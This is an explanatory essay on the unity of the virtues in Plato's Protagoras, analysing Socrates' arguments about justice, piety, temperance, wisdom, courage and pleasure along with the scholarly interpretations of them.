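# The Socratic thesis that all virtues are one form of knowledge

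## The question Socrates asks about the virtues

In Plato's *Protagoras*, a dialogue from the early fourth century BCE, Socrates argues that justice, piety, temperance, courage and wisdom are in some sense one thing, and that this thing is knowledge. This thesis is called the unity of the virtues. Most people, then and now, would disagree, because they can think of soldiers who were brave but cruel, or of honest people who were foolish.

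What Socrates means by "one thing" is still a matter of dispute. He might mean that the five names belong to a single state of the soul, or that the five always come together, or that a single body of knowledge underlies all of them. The dispute starts from a short exchange at 329c–330b. (Numbers like these refer to the pages of a sixteenth-century edition of Plato, and modern editions print them in the margin.)

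Socrates left no writings, and Plato never speaks in his own voice (*Plato's Ethics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003), so readers disagree about whether the character Socrates speaks for the real man or for Plato. *Never-ending Crisis* (Linderborg 2023) traces the long history of this "Socratic problem". Many scholars follow Gregory Vlastos in treating the shorter ethical dialogues as the historical Socrates' teaching, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Socrates quotes the view that we have only a set of possible Socrateses. By convention, "Socrates" without further comment means Plato's character.

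### How the question comes up

In the story Socrates tells a friend, a young man named Hippocrates wakes him before dawn with the news that Protagoras of Abdera is in Athens. Protagoras is the most celebrated of the sophists, travelling teachers who taught for a fee. Hippocrates badly wants to become his pupil but cannot say what he would learn (312e). Socrates warns him that doctrines are riskier to buy than food. A buyer can carry food home in a jar and ask an expert about it before eating any, but a doctrine goes straight into the soul (314a–b). They then go to the house of Callias, where Protagoras is staying.

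Socrates asks what Hippocrates will get for his money. Protagoras promises that Hippocrates will go home a better man every day. Socrates asks what he will be better at, and Protagoras replies that he will be better at managing his household and at speaking and acting in the affairs of the city (318a–319a).

Socrates doubts that anyone can teach virtue. When the Athenian Assembly discusses a building project, it sends for builders and shouts down amateurs. When it discusses how to govern, it will listen to a smith or a shoemaker, and nobody asks who trained him. Pericles, the leading statesman of the time, gave his sons excellent teachers in other subjects but never passed on his own virtue (319b–320b).

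Protagoras answers with a long speech. In its opening myth, Zeus distributes justice and respect to everyone, because cities cannot exist if only a few people have them. Parents, schools and laws then teach virtue from childhood on, he says, so asking who teaches it is like asking who teaches Greek (327e). He also groups justice, temperance and piety together as "a man's virtue" (325a, in W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation). Socrates says he is convinced except on one small point, whether these qualities are one thing or several.

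Socrates' question bears directly on what Protagoras is selling, though it looks like a change of subject. If a person can have one virtue without the others, a pupil could finish the course braver but just as dishonest, and the promise of "a better man" means little until Protagoras explains which virtues he teaches. At the end of the dialogue (361a–c), Socrates himself connects the question to whether virtue can be taught. If virtue is entirely knowledge, he says, it would be surprising if it were not teachable, and if it is something other than knowledge, it clearly is not teachable. By then the two men have more or less swapped sides, and Socrates proposes that they find out what virtue is before returning to whether anyone can teach it.

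### What the Greek words cover

"Virtue" translates *aretē*, a broader word than the English one. Greek speakers used it for any excellence that leads to success, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*. Socrates uses it more specifically for the ability to do what is right and to resist doing wrong, which he thinks of as the soul's counterpart to bodily health.

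The short dictionary of Perseus, an online library of classical texts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy between them give the names of the five virtues roughly these ranges:

| Virtue | Greek | Range of the word |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | *dikaiosynē* | Righteousness as well as justice; related words can cover all right and wrong dealings with other people |
| Piety | *hosiotēs* | Holiness (Lamb's translation); traditionally it bears on oaths, family, the weak and the gods |
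| Temperance | *sōphrosynē* | Soundness of mind, moderation, discretion |
| Courage | *andreia* | Manliness; Socrates extends it from war to illness, poverty and politics |
| Wisdom | *sophia* | Anything from professional expertise to wisdom in a looser sense |

Temperance causes the most trouble, because the Greek word, *sōphrosynē*, has no good English equivalent. "Self-control" suggests one part of a person holding down another, but the Socrates of these dialogues treats the soul as undivided. *Sōphrosynē* also suggests good sense, so the claim that temperance and wisdom are closely related would have sounded much less odd to a Greek audience than it does to an English one.

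The words *epistēmē*, usually translated as "knowledge", and *technē*, usually translated as "craft" or "art", also matter for the claim that virtue is knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistêmê and Technê* (2003) warns that these translations can import a modern division between theory and practice. Socrates' favourite examples of knowledge are medicine and navigation. A craft in this sense is a body of expert knowledge that people can learn from a teacher. Its practitioner should have mastered the whole field and be able to explain the craft's aim.

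The knowledge Socrates has in mind requires more than a few correct opinions about justice, just as being a doctor requires more than having heard that willow bark helps with pain. It is less clear how far he believes in the comparison between virtue and craft. He may be using it mainly against people who claim to teach virtue, since anyone who sells lessons in something ought to be able to explain what that expertise is.

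### The exchange at 329c–330b

Socrates first asks Protagoras whether virtue is a single thing that has justice, temperance and piety as its parts, or whether these are, in Lamb's translation, "all names of the same single thing" (329d). Protagoras finds the question easy and answers that virtue is one thing and the others are parts of it.

Things can have parts in different ways. The parts of a face are the mouth, nose, eyes and ears, each of a different kind. The parts of a lump of gold differ from one another, and from the whole lump, only in size. Protagoras says the virtues are like the parts of a face.

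Socrates then asks whether some people have one of these parts and others another, or whether anyone who has one must have them all. Protagoras thinks people can clearly have one without the rest, "since many are brave but unjust", in Lamb's translation, and many are just but not wise (329e). His answer adds courage and wisdom to the three virtues Socrates had named in his opening question, making five. Socrates checks that these two are also parts of virtue, and Protagoras replies that they are and that wisdom is the greatest of the parts.

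Finally, Socrates asks what each part of virtue does. An eye differs from an ear both in itself and in its function, and Protagoras agrees that the virtues differ from one another in both ways. Socrates sums up by saying that no part of virtue is like any other. In listing the parts, however, he replaces the earlier "wisdom" with "knowledge" (330b), and Protagoras does not object. The substitution is small, but Socrates will end up arguing that all the virtues are knowledge, and he has already called one of them by that name.

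Whether the virtues resemble each other and whether a person can have one without the others are separate questions, which is presumably why Socrates asks both. The parts of a face differ from each other but ordinarily occur together, so Protagoras could have compared the virtues to them and still held that nobody is brave without being just. Pieces of gold are all alike, yet a person can easily own one and not another. Protagoras goes beyond what his comparison with a face requires when he says that some people are brave but unjust.

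*Sophia kai epistēmē … kratiston* notes that all this makes Protagoras' position quite precise, but that Socrates' own view is much harder to extract. Socrates is asking questions here, and when an imaginary critic attributes the answers to him shortly afterwards, he protests that he "was only the questioner" (331a). Devereux (1992), in *The Unity of the Virtues in Plato's Protagoras and Laches*, objects that nothing Socrates says in the passage endorses the gold comparison, so we can't assume he favours it just because Protagoras picks the face. He might equally prefer the option that Protagoras turned down at the start, that there is one thing with several names, or he might be undecided. Socrates asks the question again at 349b, this time about all five names.

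### Three ways for the virtues to be one

Scholars have found at least three different relations in the question.

The strongest view is that the virtues are identical, meaning that their names all refer to the same state of the soul. People in Oxford may call a road the London road while people in London call it the Oxford road. The two names differ in meaning but refer to the same road. Devereux explains that on this view, courage and temperance are both defined as the knowledge of good and evil, that is, of what benefits and harms a human life.

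Inseparability is the weaker claim that the virtues are distinct, each with its own definition, but that whoever has one has all the others. Similarly, every coin with a heads side has a tails side, though the two sides are different.

In the third relation, the virtues share an essence but differ in some other respect, such as the situations in which people use them. Splitting a restaurant bill and doubling a recipe, for example, are both arithmetic, used in different situations. Similarly, courage might be the knowledge of good and bad as it applies to danger, and justice the same knowledge as it applies to other people.

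Identity entails inseparability. Write *J* for justice and *C* for courage:

- Identity: *J* = *C*.
- Inseparability: for every person *x*, *x* has *J* if and only if *x* has *C*.

If *J* = *C*, then anyone who has *J* has *C*, and vice versa, because they are the same thing. But two things can always occur together without being identical. Every coin has heads if and only if it has tails, yet heads and tails are different sides.

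If the virtues are identical, they trivially share an essence, but the converse does not hold. Whether a shared essence makes them inseparable depends on what else each virtue requires. If the bill and the recipe require only arithmetic, anyone who can manage one can manage the other. If the recipe also requires some experience of cooking, someone could manage the bill but not the recipe.

A single genuine example of a brave but unjust man would refute inseparability, and identity along with it. But if Socrates could show that no such person exists, because everyone who seems to fit the description is either not really brave or not really unjust, he would establish only that courage and justice are inseparable. To show that they are identical, he would need a further argument about what courage and justice are.

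### What Socrates wants from a definition

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Socrates requires an answer to a question like "What is courage?" to cover every case of courage, exclude everything else, and explain why those cases are courageous. The dialogues in which he looks for definitions consist largely of failed attempts to give such an answer.

In the *Laches*, the general Laches proposes that courage is staying at one's post and not running away. This definition is too narrow, because Socrates had shown remarkable courage during a retreat, as Laches has just told the others. In the *Charmides*, the teenager Charmides suggests that temperance is a kind of quietness. This definition is too broad, because temperance is always a fine thing, while quietness is fine only on some occasions.

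The demand for an explanation is the least obvious of the three. In the *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro, who claims special knowledge of religious matters, consider the proposal that the pious is what all the gods love. Socrates rejects it, even though it might be true of every pious act and of nothing else. The gods love pious acts because they are pious, so their love cannot make the acts pious. Similarly, a figure is a triangle because it has three straight sides, not because it pleases geometers, even if every triangle does please them.

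Socrates is looking for one stable feature that all pious acts share and that makes them pious, which is more than a dictionary would give him. He assumes that there is such a feature. A sceptic could reply that brave acts have no single thing in common, only overlapping resemblances. Socrates does not consider this possibility. If the sceptic were right, it would be difficult even to state the claim that all five virtues are one.

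His third requirement also distinguishes identity from inseparability. If every brave person were just and every just person brave, "the quality that makes people just" would belong to all brave people and to nobody else, so it would meet the first two requirements for a definition of courage. It would meet the third only if the quality that makes people just is also what makes them brave.

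## The arguments about justice, piety, temperance and wisdom

Socrates gives three short arguments about pairs of virtues (330b–334c). Without defining the virtues, he argues that the two in each pair cannot be as different as an eye and an ear. Protagoras resists the first conclusion, accepts the second very reluctantly, and does not let Socrates finish the third argument.

An argument like these can fail because a premise is false or because the argument is invalid, which means that its conclusion could be false even if all its premises were true.

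### Justice and piety

Socrates imagines a stranger questioning him and Protagoras. The stranger asks whether justice is itself just or unjust, and both men say it is just. He asks the same about piety, and Socrates, pretending to be annoyed, replies that nothing else could be pious if piety itself were not. The stranger then brings up Protagoras' claim that no part of virtue is like any other. Socrates asks whether, in that case, piety is "not just, and therefore unjust", and justice is impious (331a, in Lamb's translation of Plato).

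Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Justice is just (330c).
2. Piety is pious (330d–e).
3. No part of virtue is like any other (Protagoras' view, 330b).
4. So piety is not just, and justice is not pious (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. Whatever is not just is unjust, and whatever is not pious is impious.
6. So piety is unjust, and justice is impious (from 4 and 5).
7. But piety is not unjust, and justice is not impious.
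8. So piety is just, and justice is pious (from 5 and 7), and premise 3 is false.
9. So justice and piety are the same thing or extremely alike (331b).

Step 4 depends on premises 1 and 2. If piety were just, it would share a quality with justice, which premise 3 rules out.

Premise 5 is the one critics attack. "Hot" and "not hot" are contradictories, so exactly one of them is true of any bowl of water. "Hot" and "cold" are only contraries, which cannot both be true of the water but are both false if it is lukewarm. Socrates treats "pious" and "impious" as contradictories, which leaves no room for anything in between. Klosko (1979), in *Toward a Consistent Interpretation of the Protagoras*, finds the same false choice at the start, when the stranger asks whether justice is just or unjust. He points out that Plato understood the mistake, since in the *Symposium* (201e–202a) the priestess Diotima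 corrects Socrates for assuming that whatever is not beautiful must be ugly. Klosko concludes that the mistake in the *Protagoras* is deliberate, a trick in a debating contest.

One could try to save premise 5 by restricting it to states of character and arguing that anything that governs behaviour must make people act either piously or impiously. This still seems too strong. A man who repays a loan to his neighbour acts justly, but the gods may not care whether he repays it.

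A more cautious argument would drop premise 5 and keep premise 7, to show that justice never makes anyone impious and piety never makes anyone unjust. Even this is open to dispute. In the *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro's family thinks it is impious for him to prosecute his father for a killing, although he believes justice demands it.

Protagoras replies that the matter is not so simple, but that Socrates may assume that justice is pious if he likes. Socrates declines, because he wants to test what the two of them actually think rather than an assumption (331c). Protagoras then makes the better point that anything resembles anything else in some way, even white and black or the parts of a face, so it isn't fair to call two things alike because of one small similarity (331d–e). Socrates, surprised, asks whether justice and piety have only a small similarity. Protagoras says that they have more than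 that, but less than Socrates believes, and Socrates drops the subject.

Klosko thinks Protagoras recognized that "just" and "unjust" are a false choice. This gives Protagoras too much credit, since he never suggests that something might be neither. His objection applies to the move from step 8 to step 9, and it is correct. Sharing two qualities does not make justice and piety "the same or extremely alike". Salt and sugar, for example, are both white and soluble but taste very different.

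Protagoras's reply also contradicts his agreement at 330b that the virtues are completely unlike one another. If any two things are alike in some respect, then so are any two virtues. Premise 3 is therefore false by his own account, so Socrates hardly needed to argue against it.

The hedge in step 9 fits the method. Identical things share all their qualities, so a single difference proves two things distinct, but a few shared qualities cannot prove them identical. Socrates keeps the hedge at 333b, where he says, in Lamb's translation, that temperance and wisdom must be "one thing" but that justice and piety had turned out to be "almost the same thing". Devereux uses this contrast against Vlastos, who takes "justice is pious" to be a statement about just people. Vlastos had objected that if Socrates thought the virtues identical, he should have argued outright that justice is piety. Devereux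 replies that the missing argument is equally a problem for Vlastos, and that defenders of identity have a plausible way to deal with it.

### How justice can be just

Both speakers find premises 1 and 2 too obvious to discuss, but the premises are hard to interpret. People, laws and verdicts can be just, but justice itself does not pay debts or keep promises. Scholars call a sentence such as "justice is just" a self-predication, because it seems to apply a quality to itself. In an article on this passage, Wolfsdorf reviews the attempts to make sense of such sentences.

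Some scholars read "justice is just" as a statement of what justice is, and so as an identity, which would make it obviously true. But "justice is pious" should then be an identity too, and Socrates would have no reason to replace it with the weaker claim that justice and piety are alike.

Henry Teloh, and Devereux in an earlier paper, suggested that Socrates relies on the causal principle that whatever gives a thing some quality must have that quality itself. Fire, for example, makes things hot and is itself hot, and by the same principle justice must be just because it makes people just. The principle does not hold in general, since a whetstone makes knives sharp without being sharp. Wolfsdorf objects that Socrates never states the principle here, and that Protagoras, who agrees to premise 1 at once, gives no sign of having the principle in mind.

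John Malcolm proposed a broader sense of "just", in which a thing is just if it keeps to its own nature and function. Wolfsdorf answers that unity also keeps to its own nature, so Socrates could show equally easily that justice is similar to unity, and the argument would prove almost nothing. Malcolm's reading also makes it hard to see why Protagoras accepts that piety is pious but hesitates over whether it is just.

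Wolfsdorf's own solution starts from the ordinary use of "just" and "pious". When Greek writers paired these adjectives, "just" meant fitting or lawful towards human beings, and "pious" meant fitting or lawful towards the gods. Socrates draws the same distinction in the *Gorgias* (507b). Many kinds of things can be just in this sense, for different reasons. A treaty can be just because of the way the parties ratified it, and a law because of the behaviour it promotes. Similarly, a diet is healthy because it keeps people healthy, not because it is itself in good health. Wolfsdorf argues that the nouns "justice" and "piety" refer here to lasting dispositions of the soul. "Justice is just" then means that the disposition of justice leads to conduct and social conditions that are fitting among human beings.

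Socrates asks how anything else could be pious if piety itself were not pious. C. C. W. Taylor had objected that an earlier proposal of this kind, by David Savan, gives "pious" two meanings in this question, though the word seems to have the same meaning both times. Wolfsdorf replies that the ordinary meaning is the same in both places, and only how a thing comes to be fitting varies.

I don't think we should ask for more precision here than Greek usage supplies, and Wolfsdorf's reading explains how the conversation goes. Justice trivially leads to just conduct, but someone who thinks justice and piety are distinct may well hesitate over whether justice also leads to conduct that is fitting towards the gods. The reading also explains why Socrates never says that courage is courageous. "Brave", "wise" and "temperate" imply a mind in a way that "just" and "pious" do not. For example, an act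 can be just whatever the agent had in mind, but it can't be brave if the agent hasn't noticed the danger.

However, this makes step 9 even weaker. A diet and a daily walk can both be healthy without being alike. Wolfsdorf quotes Jerome Wakefield's related point that an insect's eye and a human eye may have the same power but be built quite differently. If justice and piety both promote just and pious conduct, they have similar effects, but they may not be similar states of the soul.

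### Temperance and wisdom

Socrates now turns to another pair and another method. He asks about opposites, and Protagoras answers mostly with "yes".

1. Folly is the opposite of wisdom (332a).
2. People who do not act rightly act foolishly, and are not temperate in acting that way (332b).
3. So acting foolishly is the opposite of acting temperately (332b).
4. Foolish acts come from folly, and temperate acts come from temperance (332b–c).
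5. Acts done in opposite ways come from opposite sources (332c).
6. So folly is the opposite of temperance (332e).
7. Each thing has only one opposite (332c).
8. So wisdom and temperance are one thing (333b).

The last step is valid. If Ann has exactly one child, and the dentist and the mayor are both children of Ann, then the dentist is the mayor. Likewise, if folly has exactly one opposite, and wisdom and temperance are both opposites of folly, then wisdom is temperance. Unlike the argument about justice and piety, this one is meant to prove identity and would do so if its premises were true, so any fault must be in an earlier step.

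Boise State University's *The Protagoras*, an online outline of the dialogue's arguments, treats step 3 as a premise that Protagoras grants. Klosko finds the earlier mistake again in the move from step 2 to step 3. In step 2, people who act foolishly in this way are *not temperate*, but in step 3 they act in the *opposite* way to temperate people. Someone who scratches an ear is not displaying temperance, but is not doing the opposite either.

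Socrates has a defence here that he lacked before, because just before step 2 Protagoras agreed that people who act rightly and usefully are acting temperately (332a). Together with step 2, this leaves hardly any acts that are neither temperate nor foolish, since right acts are temperate and acts that are not right are foolish. But if this is how the argument works, Protagoras made his mistake several questions earlier. A soldier who holds a bridge against the enemy acts rightly and usefully. Since Protagoras thinks that courage and temperance are different, he had no reason to agree that all right and useful conduct is temperate.

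Step 5 rests on a few examples. What people do with strength they do strongly, what they do with weakness they do weakly, and likewise for speed and slowness. Socrates provides a counterexample soon afterwards, while he and Protagoras are arguing about the length of answers. He compares Protagoras to Criso, a champion runner, and says that Criso can run slowly but he himself cannot run fast (336a). When Criso slows down to keep someone company, his slow running does not come from slowness. If skill can produce both fast and slow running, a person's opposite acts need not come from opposite states.

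Most of the criticism concerns the word for folly, *aphrosynē*. Critics say that in step 1, where Socrates opposes it to wisdom, it means a lack of understanding, but that in step 6, where he opposes it to temperance, it means a lack of restraint, as when someone drinks too much. Step 7 is plausible only for words used in one sense. Klosko cites an example from Aristotle's *Topics*, a handbook on argument. The opposite of a sharp note is a flat one, but the opposite of a sharp blade is a dull one, so "sharp" has two opposites because it has two senses. Socrates uses the same Greek word in one of his own examples for step 7, where he specifies "shrill *in the voice*", but he does not qualify "folly" in this way.

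Klosko thinks Socrates is probably equivocating, and lists several scholars who agree, but allows that the text is too brief to prove it. He also notes, following Taylor, that Greek usage permits a single sense, and the best repair of the argument starts from this point. *Aphrosynē* and *sōphrosynē* share a root that means "mind", so the first is roughly mindlessness and the second soundness of mind. If folly means a lack of good sense about how to act throughout the argument, its opposite is good sense about how to act. That is a fair description of *sōphrosynē*, and also of *sophia* when the subject is conduct rather than geometry or carpentry. Steps 1 and 6 are then both plausible with the word in one sense, and the conclusion follows.

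The repaired argument proves less than it seems to. Protagoras could accept that good sense is good sense and still insist that temperance involves something more, such as control over one's appetites. A man may know that he should stop drinking but still pour himself another cup. To rule out this possibility, Socrates has to show that people who see what is best always do it, and he does not argue for that until much later in the dialogue.

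Step 7 is also open to doubt even without any ambiguity. Aristotle later held that a virtue typically lies between two vices, so that courage has both cowardice and rashness as opposites. Socrates supports the step with only three pairs (beautiful and ugly, good and evil, shrill and deep), each marking the ends of a single scale. Temperance does not fit this pattern if it lies in the middle of a scale, as Aristotle thought.

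Socrates ends by telling Protagoras that he must give up either the rule that each thing has only one opposite or the claim that wisdom and temperance are different. Protagoras could have questioned the rule or asked what "folly" meant, but he does neither.

### Temperance and justice

If Socrates could now show that temperance is the same as justice, he would have connected his two pairs of virtues. He asks whether a man can be temperate in acting unjustly. Protagoras says that he would be ashamed to agree, although many people do (333c), and they decide that he will answer for these people. Two pages earlier, Socrates had refused to go on when Protagoras agreed only with an "if". Now he says that he doesn't mind whether the answers are Protagoras' own opinion, since his main purpose is to test the argument.

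The agreed steps are few:

1. Some people are temperate in acting unjustly (what the many say).
2. Being temperate is being sensible (333d).
3. Being sensible in acting unjustly is planning one's injustice well.
4. People plan their injustice well only if they fare well by it.
5. Some things are good.

Socrates then asks whether good things are those that are profitable to human beings. Protagoras, by now irritated, answers that he calls some things good even when they are not. When Socrates asks him to explain, he does so at length (334a–c). Some foods and drugs are useless to people but good for horses, cattle or dogs. Dung is good for a plant's roots but ruins its young shoots. Oil is terrible for plants and for the hair of other animals but good for human hair. It also benefits the outside of the body but harms the inside, so doctors let the sick have only a little of it in their food.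 The company applauds. Socrates complains that he is too forgetful for long answers, the two men quarrel about procedure, and Socrates gets up to leave. The others persuade him to stay, but he never returns to the argument.

Socrates probably meant to continue by getting Protagoras to agree that injustice does not profit the person who commits it. It would follow that nobody fares well by acting unjustly, nobody plans injustice well, and nobody is temperate in acting unjustly, contrary to what the many say. This would be a valid argument by reduction to absurdity, but the premise about profit is very hard to establish, and Plato's Socrates needs much of the *Gorgias* and the *Republic* to argue for it. Protagoras' long speech had offered only a partial substitute, when he said that our neighbours' justice is to our advantage (327b). That explains why people want their neighbours to be just,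 but a thief could accept it and still think that his own injustice profits him.

The speech about oil and dung does little to weaken Socrates' argument. He needs only the notion of what is good *for the person who acts unjustly*, so he can ignore what is good for horses or olive trees. The example of oil might have helped him, since he could have said that stolen money is good for a man's purse and bad for his soul. But if a thing can benefit a person in one respect and harm him in another, then "Do they fare well by their injustice?" may have no simple answer, and step 4 needs some way of weighing the benefit against the harm.

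Even if completed, the argument would not prove that temperance and justice are identical. It would show that no act is both temperate and unjust, but not that every temperate act is just. Declining a third piece of cake, for example, is temperate but neither just nor unjust. Assuming that whatever is not unjust is just would repeat the earlier mistake. The argument would also allow a man to be temperate at dinner and unjust in court, because Socrates asked only whether people are temperate *in* acting unjustly.

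### What the three conclusions would add up to

Molinelli (2018), in *How Many ἀρεταί in Plato's Protagoras?*, reads the three arguments together. Identity is transitive, so if *A* = *B* and *B* = *C*, then *A* = *C*. If justice is identical with piety, temperance with wisdom, and temperance with justice, then all four are one thing, and three identities are enough to establish all six pairs. If courage is also identical with wisdom, as Socrates argues later, then four identities establish all ten pairs among the five virtues. Molinelli thinks that Socrates relies on this reasoning, without spelling it out, when he says at the end that he has been trying to show that all these things are knowledge (361b).

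The chain needs three identities, but Socrates states only that temperance and wisdom are one thing. He claims that justice and piety are either identical or very alike, and likeness between neighbours in a chain does not guarantee likeness between its ends. Each shade on a paint card may be almost the same as the next, even though the first is white and the last is dark grey. Likeness also would not make justice and piety inseparable, just as it does not make the pieces of gold inseparable.

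The unfinished argument matters most because it is the only one that connects justice and piety with temperance and wisdom. Without it, Socrates could be right that the two virtues in each pair are one thing, and a man could still be wise and temperate but unjust and impious. The many believe something close to this, and Protagoras said he would be ashamed to admit it.

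## The arguments about courage and pleasure

After the quarrel about long answers and a discussion of a poem by Simonides, Socrates repeats his question about the five names (349b). Protagoras now thinks that four of the virtues are fairly similar but courage is very different, because many people are extremely unjust, impious, dissolute and ignorant but outstandingly brave (349d). Molinelli, in *Is wisdom courage?*, calls this a desperate last defence, since courage is the only virtue that Socrates has not yet equated with another. It is also the virtue for which Protagoras' view is most plausible.

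Socrates attacks the new position twice. His first argument takes up about a page of Plato's text, and his second, which relies on a discussion of pleasure, takes up about nine.

### Divers, horsemen and light-armed soldiers

Socrates first asks whether the brave are confident. (The Greek word is *tharraleos*, which Lamb translates as "bold".) Protagoras says that they are, and that they go eagerly where most people are afraid to go. The argument then runs:

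1. The brave are confident (349e).
2. Every part of virtue is fine, so courage is fine (349e).
3. People with knowledge are more confident than people without it, and more confident than they were before they learned (350a–b).
4. Some people without knowledge are confident too (350b).
5. These people are mad rather than brave, since otherwise courage would be something base (350b).
6. The wisest are the most confident and, being the most confident, are the bravest (350c).
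7. So wisdom is courage (350c).

The examples for step 3 are divers who go down into wells, trained horsemen, and light-armed soldiers who have practised with small shields. Protagoras anticipates the point of the questions and states the generalization himself.

Protagoras then objects that he agreed only that the brave are confident. Nobody asked him whether the confident are brave, and he would have answered "Not all" (350c–d). Step 1 allows Socrates to infer confidence from courage, but in step 6 he makes the reverse inference.

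Protagoras also argues that one could use Socrates' method to prove that wisdom is strength, since strong people are powerful and trained wrestlers are more powerful than untrained ones. In fact, he says, power can come from knowledge, madness or rage, but strength comes from the body's constitution and good nurture. Likewise, confidence can come from skill, rage or madness, but courage comes from the constitution and good nurture of the soul (351a–b).

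### Whether the objection succeeds

The objection is correct about step 6, although Protagoras may have been careless. Just before drawing his conclusion, Socrates asks again about the brave. In the manuscripts, he asks whether they are *the* confident, which in Greek would normally mean that the two groups are the same. Protagoras answers that he still says so, apparently taking it for the earlier question. Molinelli thinks that Socrates has tricked him by adding the definite article. Wolfsdorf (2006), in *Courage and Knowledge at Protagoras 349E1-351B2*, agrees about the grammar but concludes that the text is corrupt, because Socrates has just got Protagoras to agree that some confident people are not brave, and would be foolish to identify the two groups a moment later. On either account, step 6 has no good support, because Protagoras either never granted that the confident are brave or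 granted it by accident, and the claim contradicts step 5.

Socrates had a better argument available. Bianco reports in *The Unity of Courage and Wisdom in Plato's Protagoras* that Vlastos repaired the argument using only two premises. The brave are confident, and no confident people who lack wisdom are brave, so all the brave are wise. This argument is valid, and its conclusion contradicts Protagoras' claim that very ignorant people can be very brave. The parallel with wrestling does not affect it, because the matching premise, that no powerful people who lack training are strong, is false. A powerful farmhand can be strong without training.

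However, Protagoras never quite granted the second premise. González Varela (2021) points out in *Protágoras contra Sócrates* that Socrates asked only about *some* confident people without knowledge, and that these were the people Protagoras called mad. Others might be brave without being either skilled or mad, such as a poor swimmer who understands the danger but jumps into a river to save a child. González Varela therefore reads the argument as a challenge to Protagoras to say who his brave but ignorant people are, if they are not the reckless ones. He thinks the challenge is fair and that Protagoras meets it, at least for the moment, with his account of where courage comes from.

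Even the repaired argument shows only that the brave are wise. For courage and wisdom to be identical, the wise would also have to be brave. And the wisdom here is knowledge of wells, horses and shields, which someone could have while being foolish about everything else.

A further problem is that *tharraleos* can mean either "unafraid" or "willing to face danger", according to a commentary by Hubbard and Karnofsky that Bianco cites. An expert diver is unafraid because diving is not very dangerous for him, whereas Protagoras' brave men are willing to face great danger. If steps 1 and 3 use the word in these different senses, the brave and the skilled have less in common than Socrates suggests.

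Protagoras wins this exchange, but Wolfsdorf notes that his reply requires him to explain what makes natural toughness of soul a fine thing and how the good nurture that produces courage differs from learning a skill. The second task is particularly awkward for him because he charges for lessons in virtue. If the nurture consists in learning which risks are worth taking, Socrates can call it knowledge.

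### The popular view of knowledge

Socrates does not answer the objection but asks whether a person who lives pleasantly lives well. Protagoras says yes, provided the pleasures are honourable, and thinks it safer to hold that some pleasant things are bad (351b–d). Socrates then asks him what he thinks of knowledge.

According to Socrates, most people think of knowledge as a kind of slave. A man may have it, but anger, pleasure, pain, love or fear can still drag it about (352b–c). Socrates asks whether Protagoras agrees, or thinks that someone who knows what is good and bad will never act against that knowledge. Protagoras, who charges for teaching wisdom, replies that it would be disgraceful for him, of all people, to deny that wisdom and knowledge are the highest of human things. Wolfsdorf points out the humor in this reply, since Protagoras has just ridiculed the conclusion that wisdom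 is strength and now agrees that knowledge is the strongest thing there is.

Socrates and Protagoras have to explain what happens when people say that pleasure overcame them. These people say they knew what was best and were free to do it, but did something else. Philosophers now call this weakness of will, or *akrasia*. Protagoras doubts that the opinions of the many are worth examining, but Socrates says the answer will help them understand courage (353b).

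### Pleasure as the only good

Socrates conducts an imaginary conversation with the many, with Protagoras answering for them, and asks why they call some food, drink and sex bad. They object to the disease and poverty that follow, not to the enjoyment itself. Disease and poverty are bad because they bring pain and take away other pleasures (353c–354a). Military service, hard training and surgery are painful, but the many call them good because they lead to health, wealth, the safety of cities and power over others. Those things are good because they bring pleasure and relieve pain (354a–b).

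Socrates repeatedly invites the many to name a standard other than pleasure and pain by which they call things good or bad, and Protagoras agrees that they cannot. The many therefore accept that pleasure is the good and pain the bad. Socrates gives them one last chance to withdraw this claim before he uses it (354e–355a).

This position is *ethical hedonism*, a view about what is good. *Psychological hedonism* is the view that people always pursue whatever they think will bring them the most pleasure. Neither implies the other. A puritan might believe that people always pursue pleasure and that they ought to stop. Someone else might think pleasure is the only good and still be too lazy or distracted to get much of it. So far the many have accepted only ethical hedonism.

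The questions also leave out some answers the many might have given. Many Greeks thought it bad to betray a friend even if nobody suffered for it afterwards. Protagoras began with a similar reservation, about honourable pleasures, but does not mention it on behalf of the many.

### Replacing "pleasure" with "good"

The popular explanation is that a man does something bad, knowing that it is bad, because pleasure overcomes him. Socrates says that if pleasure and the good are the same thing, we should be able to use either word. The explanation then becomes that the man does something bad, knowing that it is bad, because the *good* overcomes him. Socrates imagines a rude questioner who bursts out laughing at this (355c–d).

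The questioner asks whether the good in this case deserved to defeat the bad. It can't have, or the man would not have made a mistake. But good things are unworthy of defeating bad ones only if they are smaller or fewer. So to be "overcome" is to accept greater evils in exchange for smaller goods (355d–e). Socrates then makes the replacement the other way round, using "painful" for "bad", and concludes that the man accepts more pain for less pleasure.

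It is not obvious why this is absurd, since people make bad bargains every day. Wolfsdorf (2006), in *The Ridiculousness of Being Overcome by Pleasure*, compares the main answers:

| Scholar | What is wrong with "overcome by the good" |
|---|---|
| Gallop | It implies that the man both knows and does not know that the act is bad |
| Santas | It conflicts with psychological hedonism |
| Vlastos | It implies that someone knowingly chooses the smaller of two goods, which Socrates thinks impossible |
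| Dyson | It is plainly silly, and Socrates never explains why |
| Wolfsdorf | It implies that the act contains more good than bad, although by definition it contains more bad than good |

Wolfsdorf's answer fits the order of the text best, because it gives the questioner a reason to ask about worth and size straight after laughing. It also doesn't require Socrates to rely on a psychological principle he has not yet introduced. But the contradiction arises only if "overcome" means "outweigh in value", and the many need not mean that. An advertising jingle can stay in someone's head all afternoon even if they think it is a terrible tune. Similarly, the many could say that a pleasure's pull sometimes exceeds its worth, and that this is what they were complaining about.

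To rule this out, Socrates needs to claim that a pleasure attracts people only as much as they think it is worth. If he assumes this here, he assumes what he is supposed to prove. Part of the dispute is therefore about the weighing of pleasures at 356b, where the Greek can mean either that people *should* take the greater pleasure or that they *cannot help* taking it. Gallop and Taylor choose "should", and Santas chooses "cannot help". Wolfsdorf finds the same form used of psychological necessity in the *Gorgias* (499e), but he still prefers "should", since Socrates has not yet told his listeners what people inevitably do. Klosko thinks that Socrates tacitly assumes psychological hedonism earlier, when he questions the many about what they call good. They do agree at 354c that they pursue pleasure as a good, but it doesn't follow that they always pursue the larger pleasure over the smaller.

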